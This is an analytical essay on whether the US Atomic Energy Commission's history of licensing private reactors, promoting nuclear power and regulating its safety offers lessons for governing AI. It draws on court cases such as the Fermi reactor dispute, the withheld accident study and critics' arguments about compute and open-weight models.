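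The most important difference for the AEC precedent is what a government can withhold. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that a government can keep out of other people's hands. Nobody can start a chain reaction without uranium or plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is compute, and a few companies in a few countries dominate production of advanced chips. But smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can get more out of each chip.

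Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, give chips more weight. They see the need for scarce physical inputs as a real similarity between AI and nuclear technology, and say the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's compute. They think a government could limit who builds the most advanced models by controlling access to chips. Their doubts are mainly about what happens after a model is released. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, and further training can cheaply strip out its safeguards. The AEC could take fissionable material back from a user who broke its rules, but no agency can recover every copy of a released model.

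Ownership differs too. In 1946 the American government owned almost everything that mattered in atomic energy. Klyman and Piliero report that companies around the world built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Even a government willing to impose harsh rules on AI would not start with a monopoly on the chips, talent and knowledge.

Another criticism is that AI has a wider range of uses than nuclear technology. Horowitz and Kahn call AI a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear energy's most important geopolitical use has been in weapons. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use, because a country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. But the same AI system that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

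The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who studies the IAEA, thinks nuclear technology has no natural line between civilian and military uses either. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line lay, and that governments and experts drew it through political, legal and technical negotiation. The overlap between reactor fuel and bomb material supports her view. If people had to negotiate the nuclear line, the lack of a natural line in AI makes drawing one difficult but doesn't prove it impossible.

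The remaining difference Horowitz and Kahn see between nuclear weapons and AI matters less here. They argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old, crude bomb transforms its position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They allow that superintelligence might change this. Their argument is a reason not to copy efforts to stop countries from getting their first bomb, but it is a weak objection to copying reactor licensing, because the value of civilian nuclear power also grew gradually.

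Much of this criticism concerns the IAEA and nuclear treaties, whereas the AEC was a domestic agency backed by courts and police. The papers' recommendations are also less hostile to strong regulation than their titles suggest. Horowitz and Kahn include the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, among their preferred models. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments consider requiring rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before developers deploy advanced systems.

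Röhrlich thinks the history is worth studying, but not as a blueprint. She notes that the founders of the nuclear order were as unsure about the future of nuclear energy as policymakers now are about AI. Governments took more than a decade after the war to create the first international nuclear authority, and they adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. She also thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. This is a reason not to assume that a disaster would produce good rules for AI.

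### The facts in dispute

The case for early authority and the three criticisms rest on different answers to five questions, which the record can at least partly settle.

- Did the AEC's leverage last once private companies owned reactors? Supporters of early authority need it to have survived for at least some years. Green's account implies that the desire for private investment used it up quickly.
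- Did promotion weaken safety? A conflict of interest on paper is not enough. The critics need decisions in which the AEC put off or played down a known danger in order to keep development moving.
- Did separation help? Gilinsky (2008), a former NRC commissioner, wrote that nothing had occupied the new agency's commissioners as much as sidelining the public from licensing. If he is right, the joint mandate was only part of the problem.
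- Did regulation raise the cost of nuclear power, and by enough to explain why utilities stopped ordering plants? Gilinsky found it hard to name plants that frivolous hearings had delayed, but hearings are only one way in which a regulator can add to costs.
- Is AI similar enough? The answer may differ from one lesson to another. An agency can copy the AEC's leverage only if it controls something that developers need, while the warning about promotion could apply to any regulator whose budget and reputation grow with its industry.

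## Did public control survive the arrival of private reactors?

Congress ended the AEC's monopoly on reactors in August 1954. Over the next ten years, it made the government responsible for most of the insured cost of a major accident and allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel. The AEC could still refuse a licence throughout this period, but it wanted private reactors so badly that refusal had become difficult.

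### Why Congress ended the monopoly

The United States did not need atomic electricity in 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), a later edition of the NRC's official history, reports that forecasters expected reactors to matter eventually but saw no reason to build them at once. Officials were more worried about other countries. Britain was making progress on atomic power, and in a 1953 speech AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. He thought countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet side if it won the race.

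In December 1953, after the first Soviet test of a hydrogen device, President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. He described the horror of nuclear war and proposed that governments contribute fissionable material to a stockpile under international supervision. Fenton (2023), in *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, attributes the law directly to Eisenhower's faith in atomic energy. Walker and Wellock put more weight on prestige and technological leadership. The two explanations overlap, since a working civilian reactor would show the world that America used atomic energy for more than bombs.

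Industry wanted a change too. Some utility executives had been interested in reactors for several years, but the secrecy rules of 1946 kept them from the technical data. But Congress did not give companies everything they asked for. In 1954 a spokesman for a group led by Dow Chemical and Detroit Edison complained to the Joint Committee that a company might spend a fortune on a reactor and then be refused permission to run it. Congress did not change that part of the bill, and industry spokesmen tried and failed to amend it in 1955, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961).

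### What companies could own

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* barred anyone from building, owning or running a reactor without an AEC licence. The AEC could issue commercial licences for a type of reactor only after finding in writing that the type had practical value. This finding replaced the 1946 Act's requirement of a report to Congress and a 90-day wait, which had given Congress a chance to step in before each new use began. Until then, companies could build demonstration reactors under research licences. For these, Congress told the AEC to impose only the minimum regulation needed to protect national security and public health and safety.

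Congress was stricter about fuel. The government kept ownership of all "special nuclear material", the new Act's name for fissionable material, including any plutonium made in private reactors. A reactor's owner could hold fuel under licence, and the AEC paid a "fair price" for what the reactor produced. Estep had warned that January that the government's control might weaken if companies could own such material and sell it to each other, which they could not do for at least the next ten years.

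The AEC could inspect licensed plants and demand their records. A company needed the AEC's consent to transfer a licence, and new safety rules also applied to existing licences. If the AEC revoked a licence, it could take back the fuel immediately. In cases it considered extremely important to defence or public safety, it could enter a plant and run it before completing the usual legal procedures, though it had to pay for using the plant.

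These powers were strong, but companies had more protection than under the 1946 Act. The AEC had been able to revoke the old licences at any time. Now it needed a ground, such as a false statement, a broken rule, or new information that would have justified refusing the licence. If the government took an owner's property and the owner disliked the AEC's offer, the owner could now collect 75% of it and sue for more, up from 50% under the 1946 Act.

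Congress put the federal government above the states. It defined a "person" who needed a licence to include any state or city, so a state that wanted its own reactor had to apply to the AEC. One of its reasons for federal regulation was that an accident could cause damage across state lines. State regulators kept their role in setting electricity prices, but the Act was less clear about whether a state could add its own safety rules.

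A company needed two approvals for a reactor. It first applied for a construction permit, and the AEC's staff and an outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, each reviewed the plans before the commissioners decided. The AEC would issue a conditional permit without a final design if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run that general type of reactor on the site without undue risk to the public. When the plant was finished, the company applied for an operating licence, which required the AEC to find that the actual reactor would adequately protect public health and safety.

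The two steps let companies start building while researchers were still working on safety questions. AEC officials knew this was debatable, but they saw no other way to get reactors built quickly, because nobody could write universal standards when companies were proposing several different designs and hardly anyone had run a power reactor. The arrangement also meant the AEC would make its most important decision about each plant after the owner had paid for it.

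### Courting the utilities

Few private companies hurried to enter the field after the government opened it to them. Reactors would cost much more to build and run than coal plants. At a 1957 symposium, the American Management Association concluded that atomic power was unlikely to offer quick profits for another decade. Manufacturers also worried about safety. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic business, told the Joint Committee in 1954 that accidents were possible however careful people tried to be.

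In January 1955 the AEC announced the Power Demonstration Reactor Program. It offered to do research for companies in its national laboratories, pay fixed sums towards the companies' own research, and lend them fuel free of charge for seven years. The companies would pay to build the plants and cover the other running costs.

The 1954 Act barred the AEC from spending money on building or operating licensed reactors, except through research arrangements. But Congress had defined research broadly enough to include demonstrating a reactor's practical value, so the AEC could still give a good deal of help. The same definition allowed the free fuel, because the Act required the AEC to charge commercial licensees for fuel but let it waive the charge for research.

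By August 1955 five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants, two of them without government help. This was more than the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had expected. In its July 1956 report to Congress, the AEC cited three construction permits and a first contract under the demonstration programme.

Democrats on the Joint Committee thought private reactor development was too slow. In 1956 Representative Holifield and Senator Albert Gore introduced a bill ordering the AEC to build six pilot plants of different designs. Strauss, the AEC's chairman, insisted that private industry was doing better than anyone had reason to expect. Congress narrowly rejected the bill. Two years after the 1954 Act, private ownership was still in dispute, and the AEC had to keep showing that it was the right choice. Refusing a permit would have strengthened the case for government-built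 plants.

Insurance gave the companies their best chance to bargain. Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other American industry but not enough for a serious accident near a town. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would finish its Indian Point plant near New York City but would not load the fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem. McCune told the Joint Committee in 1957 that General Electric would stop work on the Dresden plant, which it was building for a Chicago utility, unless Congress acted.

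Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that August. The government agreed to cover another $500 million of damage per accident, which brought the total to $560 million. The figure was not based on a careful estimate. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because nobody could reliably predict the damage. But Senator Clinton Anderson, who had chaired the Joint Committee when it took up the problem, did not want to give the industry a "blank check". Reactor owners had to contribute to the insurance pool as the AEC licensed their plants.

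This reversed Congress's position in the 1954 Act, which had made companies that used government fuel promise to hold the government harmless for any damage they caused. Three years later, the government was promising to pay for most of the insured damage itself. The companies got this by threatening to leave, which worked because the AEC and the Joint Committee both wanted them to stay.

Anderson used the same bill to tighten reactor licensing, with reforms he had drawn up after a quarrel over a reactor near Detroit. The bill gave the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a legal basis, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed all three changes but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

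### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of utilities and equipment manufacturers led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The site was on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, later named after Enrico Fermi, was the first that a company proposed under the AEC's demonstration programme.

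PRDC's reactor was also an unusually ambitious design, called a fast breeder. Most power reactors slow their neutrons down, which makes them better at splitting uranium-235. A fast breeder leaves them at about 10,000 miles per second and surrounds the core with a blanket of uranium-238, which turns into plutonium when neutrons strike it. PRDC expected its reactor to make about 1.2 times as much fissionable material as it used. That was attractive when uranium seemed scarce, but engineers knew much less about fast breeders than about reactors cooled with ordinary water.

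The safety advisers told the AEC in an internal report that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. They also doubted that PRDC could answer their questions by the time it wanted an operating licence, and they urged the AEC to do more experiments with fast breeders first.

Congress found out about the report by accident. At a budget hearing in June 1956, Clarence Cannon, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, suggested that PRDC had no real intention of building anything. Strauss answered that the company had already spent $8 million and that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day, while trying to show why the AEC needed research money, Murray disclosed the advisers'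 conclusions.

The Joint Committee asked for the federal experts' report on the reactor, but the AEC would share it only if the committee kept it confidential, and the committee refused. G. Mennen Williams, the governor of Michigan, where the reactor would be built, also asked for a copy. The AEC turned him down, saying it should not disclose internal documents.

The AEC's staff were more optimistic than the advisers because PRDC had agreed to run tests on the open questions. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, with Murray against. They added the word "conditional" to show that the company would have to settle the doubts before it could run the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied about safety, but he worried that waiting "might delay a very important program".

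Three labour unions, including the auto workers', challenged the permit at the end of August. The AEC held hearings in 1957 and confirmed its decision in December 1958 and again in May 1959, while construction went on. In its final decision, the AEC found reasonable assurance of safety "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit" and said it would demand more before it licensed the reactor to operate. The unions argued that the 1954 Act required the full safety finding before construction began.

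In June 1960 a federal appeals court agreed with the unions by two votes to one. Edgerton (1960), writing for the majority in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States*, warned that if companies invested heavily in the reactor without assurance that it was safe, the pressure to let it run "will be great and may be irresistible". PRDC estimated its costs at about $44 million, and the AEC expected it to go over budget. Two million people lived within 30 miles of the site, and an AEC study of hypothetical accidents had estimated that the worst could kill people up to 15 miles away. Edgerton thought Congress could not have meant to allow a reactor so close to so many people without compelling reasons.

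The third judge, Warren Burger, accepted part of this argument. He allowed that a large investment might subtly influence an agency deciding on a radio or television licence. But he could not believe that AEC members would accept a danger to the public because somebody had put 40 or 50 million dollars into "brick, mortar and steel". PRDC's members were some of the biggest companies in the country, and they knew they were risking their investment.

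The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in June 1961, with two of its nine justices dissenting. Justice William Brennan wrote that Congress had plainly intended a step-by-step procedure and that the AEC had used the same one for all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors. Both the AEC and PRDC conceded that the agency had no right to consider PRDC's investment when deciding on the operating licence. PRDC was building at its own risk and might never be allowed to run its reactor. If it did get a licence, the unions could go back to court, and the AEC would let the reactor approach full power only in stages, with a public hearing at each.

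Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, thought this was unrealistic. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. He noted that Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry in 1954. Humphrey proposed an amendment to stop construction permits from getting ahead of the licensing process, but withdrew it after the senator in charge of the bill assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent. Brennan thought the exchange concerned notices and hearings, not how much proof of safety the AEC needed before construction.

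The judges were partly answering different questions. Brennan explained what the AEC was allowed to consider, while Edgerton and Douglas predicted how its members would behave. The Court had little evidence about their behaviour because the AEC had not yet ruled on the operating licence. Brennan said the justices could not assume the AEC would exceed its powers.

The 1956 vote may be better evidence than the judges' remarks on sunk costs. By then PRDC had spent $8 million but had not broken ground. The AEC still overrode its advisers' doubts, and Vance justified this by the importance of the programme. The pressure on the AEC came largely from its own plans and would have existed even if the company had spent nothing, so money already invested could only add to it.

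The AEC licensed the reactor to begin operating in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of liquid sodium that cooled part of the core, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the plant did not release dangerous amounts of radioactivity. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

Critics can fairly say that the accident supported the advisers' caution about building a little-understood reactor so close to two cities. It is weaker evidence for Edgerton's prediction, because the AEC might have granted the operating licence on technical merits, and an accident three years later does not show whether the money swayed anyone. Defenders of the AEC can point out that the plant contained the damage, but the melt was only partial, so it is little evidence of what a worse one would have done.

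### Private fuel and the rush of orders

In 1962 the AEC told President Kennedy that six sizeable power reactors had begun operating, two of them built without a government subsidy. The industry was still fragile. It had 14 reactors, including those under construction, and none could compete with coal on cost.

Two years later, in 1964, Congress gave up the government's title to nuclear fuel. The law removed an earlier finding that federal ownership was essential to the country's defence and security, according to notes to the US Code reproduced on CustomsMobile. It also removed the finding that the use of federal property by others must be regulated, which resembled Estep's argument that the government could set safety terms because it owned the fuel.

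The practical loss was probably modest. Companies still needed a licence to hold the fuel, and the AEC still owned the large plants that enriched uranium, so an American utility that owned its fuel had no private company at home to enrich it. The AEC could also refuse an operating licence on safety grounds, regardless of who owned the uranium. But it lost a way of imposing conditions that did not depend on its powers as a regulator.

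The market changed suddenly in the mid-1960s. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the whole Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. People called this a "turnkey" contract because the utility would only have to turn a key to start the plant. General Electric expected to lose money on the plant but hoped to create a market. Its main rival, Westinghouse, made similar offers, and together the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped.

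The gamble attracted customers. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up almost half of the generating capacity they bought. Cheap contracts were part of the reason. Utilities had also begun to share power through connected networks, which made very large plants less risky, and many wanted to avoid the cost of cleaning up coal smoke.

These orders tested the AEC's leverage more severely than the Fermi reactor had, because companies were now asking for many large plants at once. Before Oyster Creek, which was designed to produce 515 megawatts of electricity, began operating in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. When vendors began offering plants of that size, utilities had experience only with units of about 200 megawatts or less. Engineers called this kind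 of scaling up "design by extrapolation". It had worked for coal plants in the 1950s, but by the late 1960s utilities were having trouble with their biggest coal units.

The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection work grew about sevenfold, so each employee had between four and five times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. One utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition and complained that the AEC's experts had "no serious economic discipline".

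The complaints are evidence that the licence still mattered. Companies with large orders and impatient customers could not start building without one, and the AEC asked them for backup equipment and cautious assumptions about accidents. It also kept an informal rule against reactors in the middle of cities. A utility had wanted to build one at Ravenswood in New York City, but local protests in 1963 did much to stop it.

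But much of the delay came from a shortage of staff and the difficulty of reviewing such large designs, not from a decision to hold the industry back. The AEC could have used its leverage to limit the size of new reactors until a large one had run for a few years. Instead, it kept approving larger plants, and it accepted suburban sites, where it relied more on safety equipment inside the plant and less on distance from people.

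### Who gave the powers away

The AEC kept the powers that came from licensing. In 1970 a company still needed the agency's permission to build a reactor and separate permission to run it. The agency could still inspect a plant and change the plant's safety requirements, and a state could not authorise a reactor on its own. Supporters of early authority can reasonably claim this as a success. Industry had twice asked that a construction permit guarantee the right to operate, and Congress had refused both times.

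The powers the government lost were those that came from ownership. Congress gave up the reactor monopoly in 1954 and title to the fuel in 1964. In 1957 it also took on liability that it had first placed on the companies. It is hard to blame a powerful industry for these changes, because Congress made its biggest concessions when the industry was small and half-hearted. There were no private power reactors in 1954, and no large commercial plant was running in August 1957. In 1964 the rush of orders was still two years away.

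Government ambition therefore explains more of the change than industry pressure does. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997), a history of regulation up to 1962, describes the AEC persistently trying to protect the public without imposing rules that would hold back the industry's growth. Companies did press for access to data in 1953 and for insurance in 1957, and their demand for quicker licences was a serious force by the late 1960s. Their early threats worked mainly because officials had already decided that the country must have private reactors soon. This fits Green's view that the national commitment to rapid development gave the companies their bargaining power.

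The AEC might not have been more patient even if Congress had kept reactors in public hands. Holifield and Gore wanted the government to build the next plants itself, and their bill would have required it to develop atomic electricity "at the maximum possible rate".

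## Did promoting nuclear power weaken its safety regulation?

In the 1960s the AEC's five commissioners both judged the safety of reactors and tried to persuade utilities to buy them. Critics blamed this joint mandate for much of what the AEC did wrong. But the AEC also had little experimental evidence, limited legal powers and too few staff, any of which could lead to a bad decision. A fair test is to ask what an agency with the same handicaps, but no duty to promote nuclear power, would have done.

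### A small office in a large agency

The AEC employed about 7,000 people throughout the 1960s, and its contractors about 125,000 more. Its regulatory staff grew from 339 in 1964 to 540 in 1971, from about 5% of the agency to about 8%. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), the second volume of the official history of nuclear regulation, also reports a 1967 estimate by Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman from 1961 to 1971, that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. Staff in other offices saw regulation as a backwater. They accepted that reactor safety was vital, but they worried that zealous regulators might interfere with their programmes and saw some advantage in keeping the regulators isolated, few and overworked.

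In 1961 the AEC's commissioners tried to separate regulation from promotion without splitting the agency. Harold Price, the head of the regulatory staff, had worked under the general manager, who also directed the rest of the agency's staff. Price now reported directly to the commissioners. From 1962 three-member boards, each with two technical experts, held the public hearings on construction permits. Once the AEC announced a hearing, the staff who had worked on the case could not discuss it privately with the board or the commissioners.

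These rules gave individual licensing cases some protection. But the commissioners still made the final decisions on both promotion and safety, and the rules did not cover research. The Division of Reactor Development and Technology, which developed new types of reactor, also controlled the money for safety experiments. Price's staff therefore depended on the AEC's developers for much of the evidence they needed.

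The AEC also kept licensing commercial reactors as research facilities. It said it could not yet find that they had "practical value", even while announcing that competitive nuclear power had arrived. Research licences spared utilities an antitrust review until Congress closed the loophole in December 1970. The practice probably helped large utilities more than it harmed safety, but a regulator with no industry to encourage would have had less reason to continue it.

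The Joint Committee had the power to restrain the AEC, but its leaders wanted reactors built quickly. By the early 1960s it authorised the AEC's whole budget, and no other committee oversaw the agency, so the AEC had no other committee to turn to for support. Holifield, who alternated with Senator John Pastore as chairman in the 1960s, complained about licensing procedures that slowed the industry and accused nuclear critics of "scare tactics". In 1962 the committee's members pushed their own staff director, James Ramey, into a seat on the AEC, although the White House thought he was too close to them.

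The committee did sometimes act as a check on the AEC. It forced the AEC to hold public hearings in 1957 and pressed for the new licensing boards in 1962, but both were procedural reforms. On the pace of development, the committee usually pushed the AEC in the direction the agency already wanted to go. After the mid-1960s, when critics began to attack the committee for weak oversight, the committee and the AEC drew closer to defend themselves.

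### The accident study that the AEC withheld

Before Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, the Joint Committee asked the AEC how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered that March in a report known as WASH-740. They guessed that the chance of a catastrophe was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The worst accident they considered could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. The property damage alone was more than 12 times the $560 million of insurance that Congress then approved, with little debate.

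In 1964 Holifield asked, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update the study before Congress considered renewing the insurance law. Ramey said yes. Brookhaven started work that summer under Kenneth Downes, a mechanical engineer. Price's deputy, the physicist Clifford Beck, led a committee of AEC officials that advised on the work. Some of the officials hoped for better results than in 1957, because engineers had learned more about reactors since then. But reactors had also grown. The first study assumed a plant producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, and the new one assumed 1,000.

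The Brookhaven team considered an accident in which the core melted, the safety equipment failed and the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor, had a large hole in it. They estimated that it would cause $17 billion of damage and significant contamination over 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres. One early estimate was up to 45,000 deaths, but the team soon decided to leave out casualties because the figures were so uncertain and would alarm people.

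Brookhaven also declined to estimate how likely such an accident was, so Beck turned to the Planning Research Corporation. Its experts looked at 1,500 reactor-years of American experience (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). They were 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year.

If a reactor's yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, the chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without one is (1 − p)^1,500, which falls to 5% when p is about one in 500. The experts thought the true chance was lower, but a clean record of that length could not show that it was much below one in 500. With 100 reactors running, a chance of one in 500 would mean a catastrophe every five years on average.

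The AEC was now in an awkward position. If Brookhaven assumed that the safety equipment worked, the study would show little radioactivity leaving the plant, and utilities would hardly seem to need government insurance. Assuming that the equipment failed would give opponents of nuclear power terrifying numbers. Commissioner John Palfrey saw another difficulty in March 1965, when the AEC was considering reactors in cities. He said the agency was treating the risk as "small enough to impose on large populations" but too big for the companies to carry. Palfrey wanted to publish the study.

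Beck had shown the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, and its chairman suggested publishing a brief statement instead of the full study. On 18 June 1965 Seaborg sent the Joint Committee a short letter, which Holifield had approved in draft. It said that major accidents had become less likely but that the damage from one could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate. Ramey persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the study. That August David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked for a copy. Palfrey, who had given up his objections, replied that no new report was "in existence or contemplated". Congress extended the insurance for ten years.

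Scientific uncertainty partly explains why the AEC withheld the damage figures, which depended on everything going wrong at once. Walker thinks engineers lost no vital knowledge as a result. But the AEC could have published the figures with a warning, as it had in 1957, and uncertainty does not explain why it showed the drafts to industry and then misled the public about them. An agency that only regulated nuclear power might also have feared a panic, but it would have had less to lose from one. Walker concludes that the AEC's "commitment to nuclear development compromised the integrity of its regulatory program".

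The AEC also made an informal truce with the coal lobby that spring. Its officials would stop attacking coal plants over air pollution, and the lobby would stop attacking reactors over safety. A regulator responsible only for safety would probably have had nothing to offer in such a bargain.

The AEC misled people about the risk, which is a serious charge, but none of this shows that it approved a less safe reactor because of the study.

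### Heated water

Steam power stations take water from a river or lake to condense their steam, then return it, usually 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer. The extra heat can harm fish and encourage plants that make the water look and smell bad. The problem is worse for nuclear plants than for coal plants because nuclear plants use their steam less efficiently. Cooling towers or ponds remove most of the heat, but they cost money and reduce the plant's output.

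In the late 1960s, members of Congress, state and federal agencies, and journalists urged the AEC to make its licensees deal with the waste heat from their plants. The AEC refused, arguing that the 1954 Act let it regulate only radiation hazards. The Justice Department and the federal courts agreed, so the AEC's narrow legal powers are a good explanation for the refusal itself.

When several members of Congress introduced bills to give the AEC authority over the warm water that nuclear plants discharged, the agency opposed them unless fossil-fuel plants had to meet the same conditions. According to Walker and Wellock, it feared that nuclear power would otherwise be at a competitive disadvantage. There was a reasonable case for equal treatment, since warm water from a coal plant is just as bad for fish. But a regulator concerned only with the effects of reactors could have accepted the authority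 and left coal plants to Congress, so the AEC's objection makes more sense coming from a promoter of nuclear power.

Congress eventually gave the AEC authority over the heated water that plants discharged, in a law that also covered most fossil-fuel plants. By then many utilities had already agreed to install cooling systems, because lawsuits, delays and bad publicity cost them more than cooling towers did. By 1971 most of the nuclear plants planned or under construction on inland waterways included such systems. The AEC's position therefore did little lasting damage to rivers, but it helped turn environmentalists, many of whom had been ambivalent about nuclear power, against it.

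### Gofman and Tamplin

Nuclear plants release small amounts of radioactivity in normal operation. The AEC set its limits so that nobody near a plant would receive more than 0.5 rem (a unit for the biological effect of radiation) a year. The average for large populations was to stay below 0.17 rem. Both figures came from committees of outside experts, and when those committees lowered their recommendations in the late 1950s, the AEC lowered its limits too. To decide how much a plant could release, it assumed that someone stood at the plant's boundary all day, every day. Most plants stayed far below the limits. In 1968 they typically released less than 3% of what the AEC allowed in liquids and less than 1% of what it allowed in gases.

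In the autumn of 1969 two scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, said these limits could be deadly. They estimated that if everyone in the United States received the permitted population dose, 17,000 more people would get cancer each year, an estimate they later raised to 32,000. They first asked the AEC to cut its limits tenfold and later to allow no releases. Gofman called the policy "legalized murder". Because the AEC paid for their laboratory, many people took them more seriously than outside critics.

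The AEC replied that Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from the effects of much higher doses, and that the whole country could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's boundary. Most radiation specialists agreed that the risk was far smaller than the two men had estimated.

The two sides disagreed partly because Gofman and Tamplin were estimating the harm the rules would allow, while the AEC was defending the plants' actual releases. If harm is proportional to dose, exposing the whole country to 1% of the permitted dose would cause 320 extra cancers a year on their higher estimate, and very few Americans lived close enough to a plant to receive even that much. It was still reasonable to ask why the rules allowed so much more than the plants needed. In June 1971 the AEC proposed new design objectives that would cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100. Industry representatives and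 some radiation specialists protested, and many critics doubted that the AEC would enforce the objectives.

The joint mandate is a poor explanation for the original limits, because an independent regulator would probably have relied on the same outside experts. The mandate may help explain why the AEC later tightened them, since the AEC wanted to reassure the public and weaken its critics' appeal as well as add a margin of protection. If so, the AEC's interest in the future of nuclear power pushed it towards a stricter rule than many specialists thought necessary.

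### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

On 1 January 1970 President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which required federal agencies to consider how their activities would affect the environment. Congress left much of the detail to the agencies, and the AEC planned to do fairly little. It proposed rules that December under which it would rely on other agencies' environmental assessments instead of making its own. Its licensing boards would consider environmental questions only if someone at the hearing raised them, and the AEC put off any such review until March 1971.

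Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the AEC and said that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act".

The AEC could not blame narrow powers this time, because Congress had just widened its duties. Its workload was a better excuse, because reactor applications had nearly overwhelmed the regulatory staff and environmental reviews would have taken people away from reactor safety. But Walker and Wellock think the AEC worried most that the reviews would delay licences. An agency that only regulated might have worried about this too, since it would have faced the same impatient utilities and electricity shortages.

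In the dispute over heated water, the AEC had read its powers narrowly. Now it read its duties narrowly too, and both readings suited the industry, which makes its position look worse.

James Schlesinger, an official from the White House budget office, replaced Seaborg as chairman that summer. He and the other commissioners decided not to appeal, although utilities feared long delays for plants that were almost finished. In October Schlesinger told a meeting of industrial groups not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles" and said it should act mainly as a referee. Congress had not changed the joint mandate, so the law must have left the commissioners some choice about how hard to promote the industry. Critics who wanted to separate promotion from regulation could answer that a later chairman might choose differently.

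### Emergency core cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because its fission products are still decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this heat can melt the fuel. Reactors therefore have an emergency core cooling system, which rapidly feeds more water into the core. Until the mid-1960s, the AEC treated the containment building as an independent last defence that would hold the radioactivity even if the emergency system failed and the fuel melted.

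The larger reactors of the late 1960s undermined this assumption. They produced more heat after shutdown, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings to match. In 1966 the AEC's outside safety advisers pressed it to study the problem. A task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge reported in October 1967 that a meltdown was very unlikely but that molten fuel could break through the containment if emergency cooling failed. Protecting the public now depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a real accident. The AEC published the report, but its press release did not mention the findings.

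The AEC was building a small reactor at its Idaho site for tests in which engineers would deliberately let the cooling water escape. In 1967 it expected the first tests with nuclear fuel to take place in 1971, but by early 1970 it expected them in late 1974.

Promotion was only one cause of the delay. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the project badly. The AEC redesigned the test to focus on emergency cooling, which was sensible but stopped most of the construction for two years. It also insisted on strict quality standards. Meanwhile, the White House was cutting budgets to help pay for the Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programmes. Budget officials asked why the AEC needed more money for safety research when it was already licensing reactors as safe. The AEC answered that it had approved most of them only for construction, and that many safety questions remained.

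But the AEC did choose how to divide the money it had. It spent about $23 million a year on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors between 1968 and 1971, down from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s. Meanwhile, it moved money into safety research for the fast breeder, which Seaborg called "a priority national goal", spending $5.2 million in the 1969 budget year and $7 million in the next. These sums were small, and breeders needed safety research too. Still, utilities were building dozens of water-cooled reactors, while a commercial breeder was years away. An agency concerned only with safety would probably have given priority to research on the reactors it was licensing.

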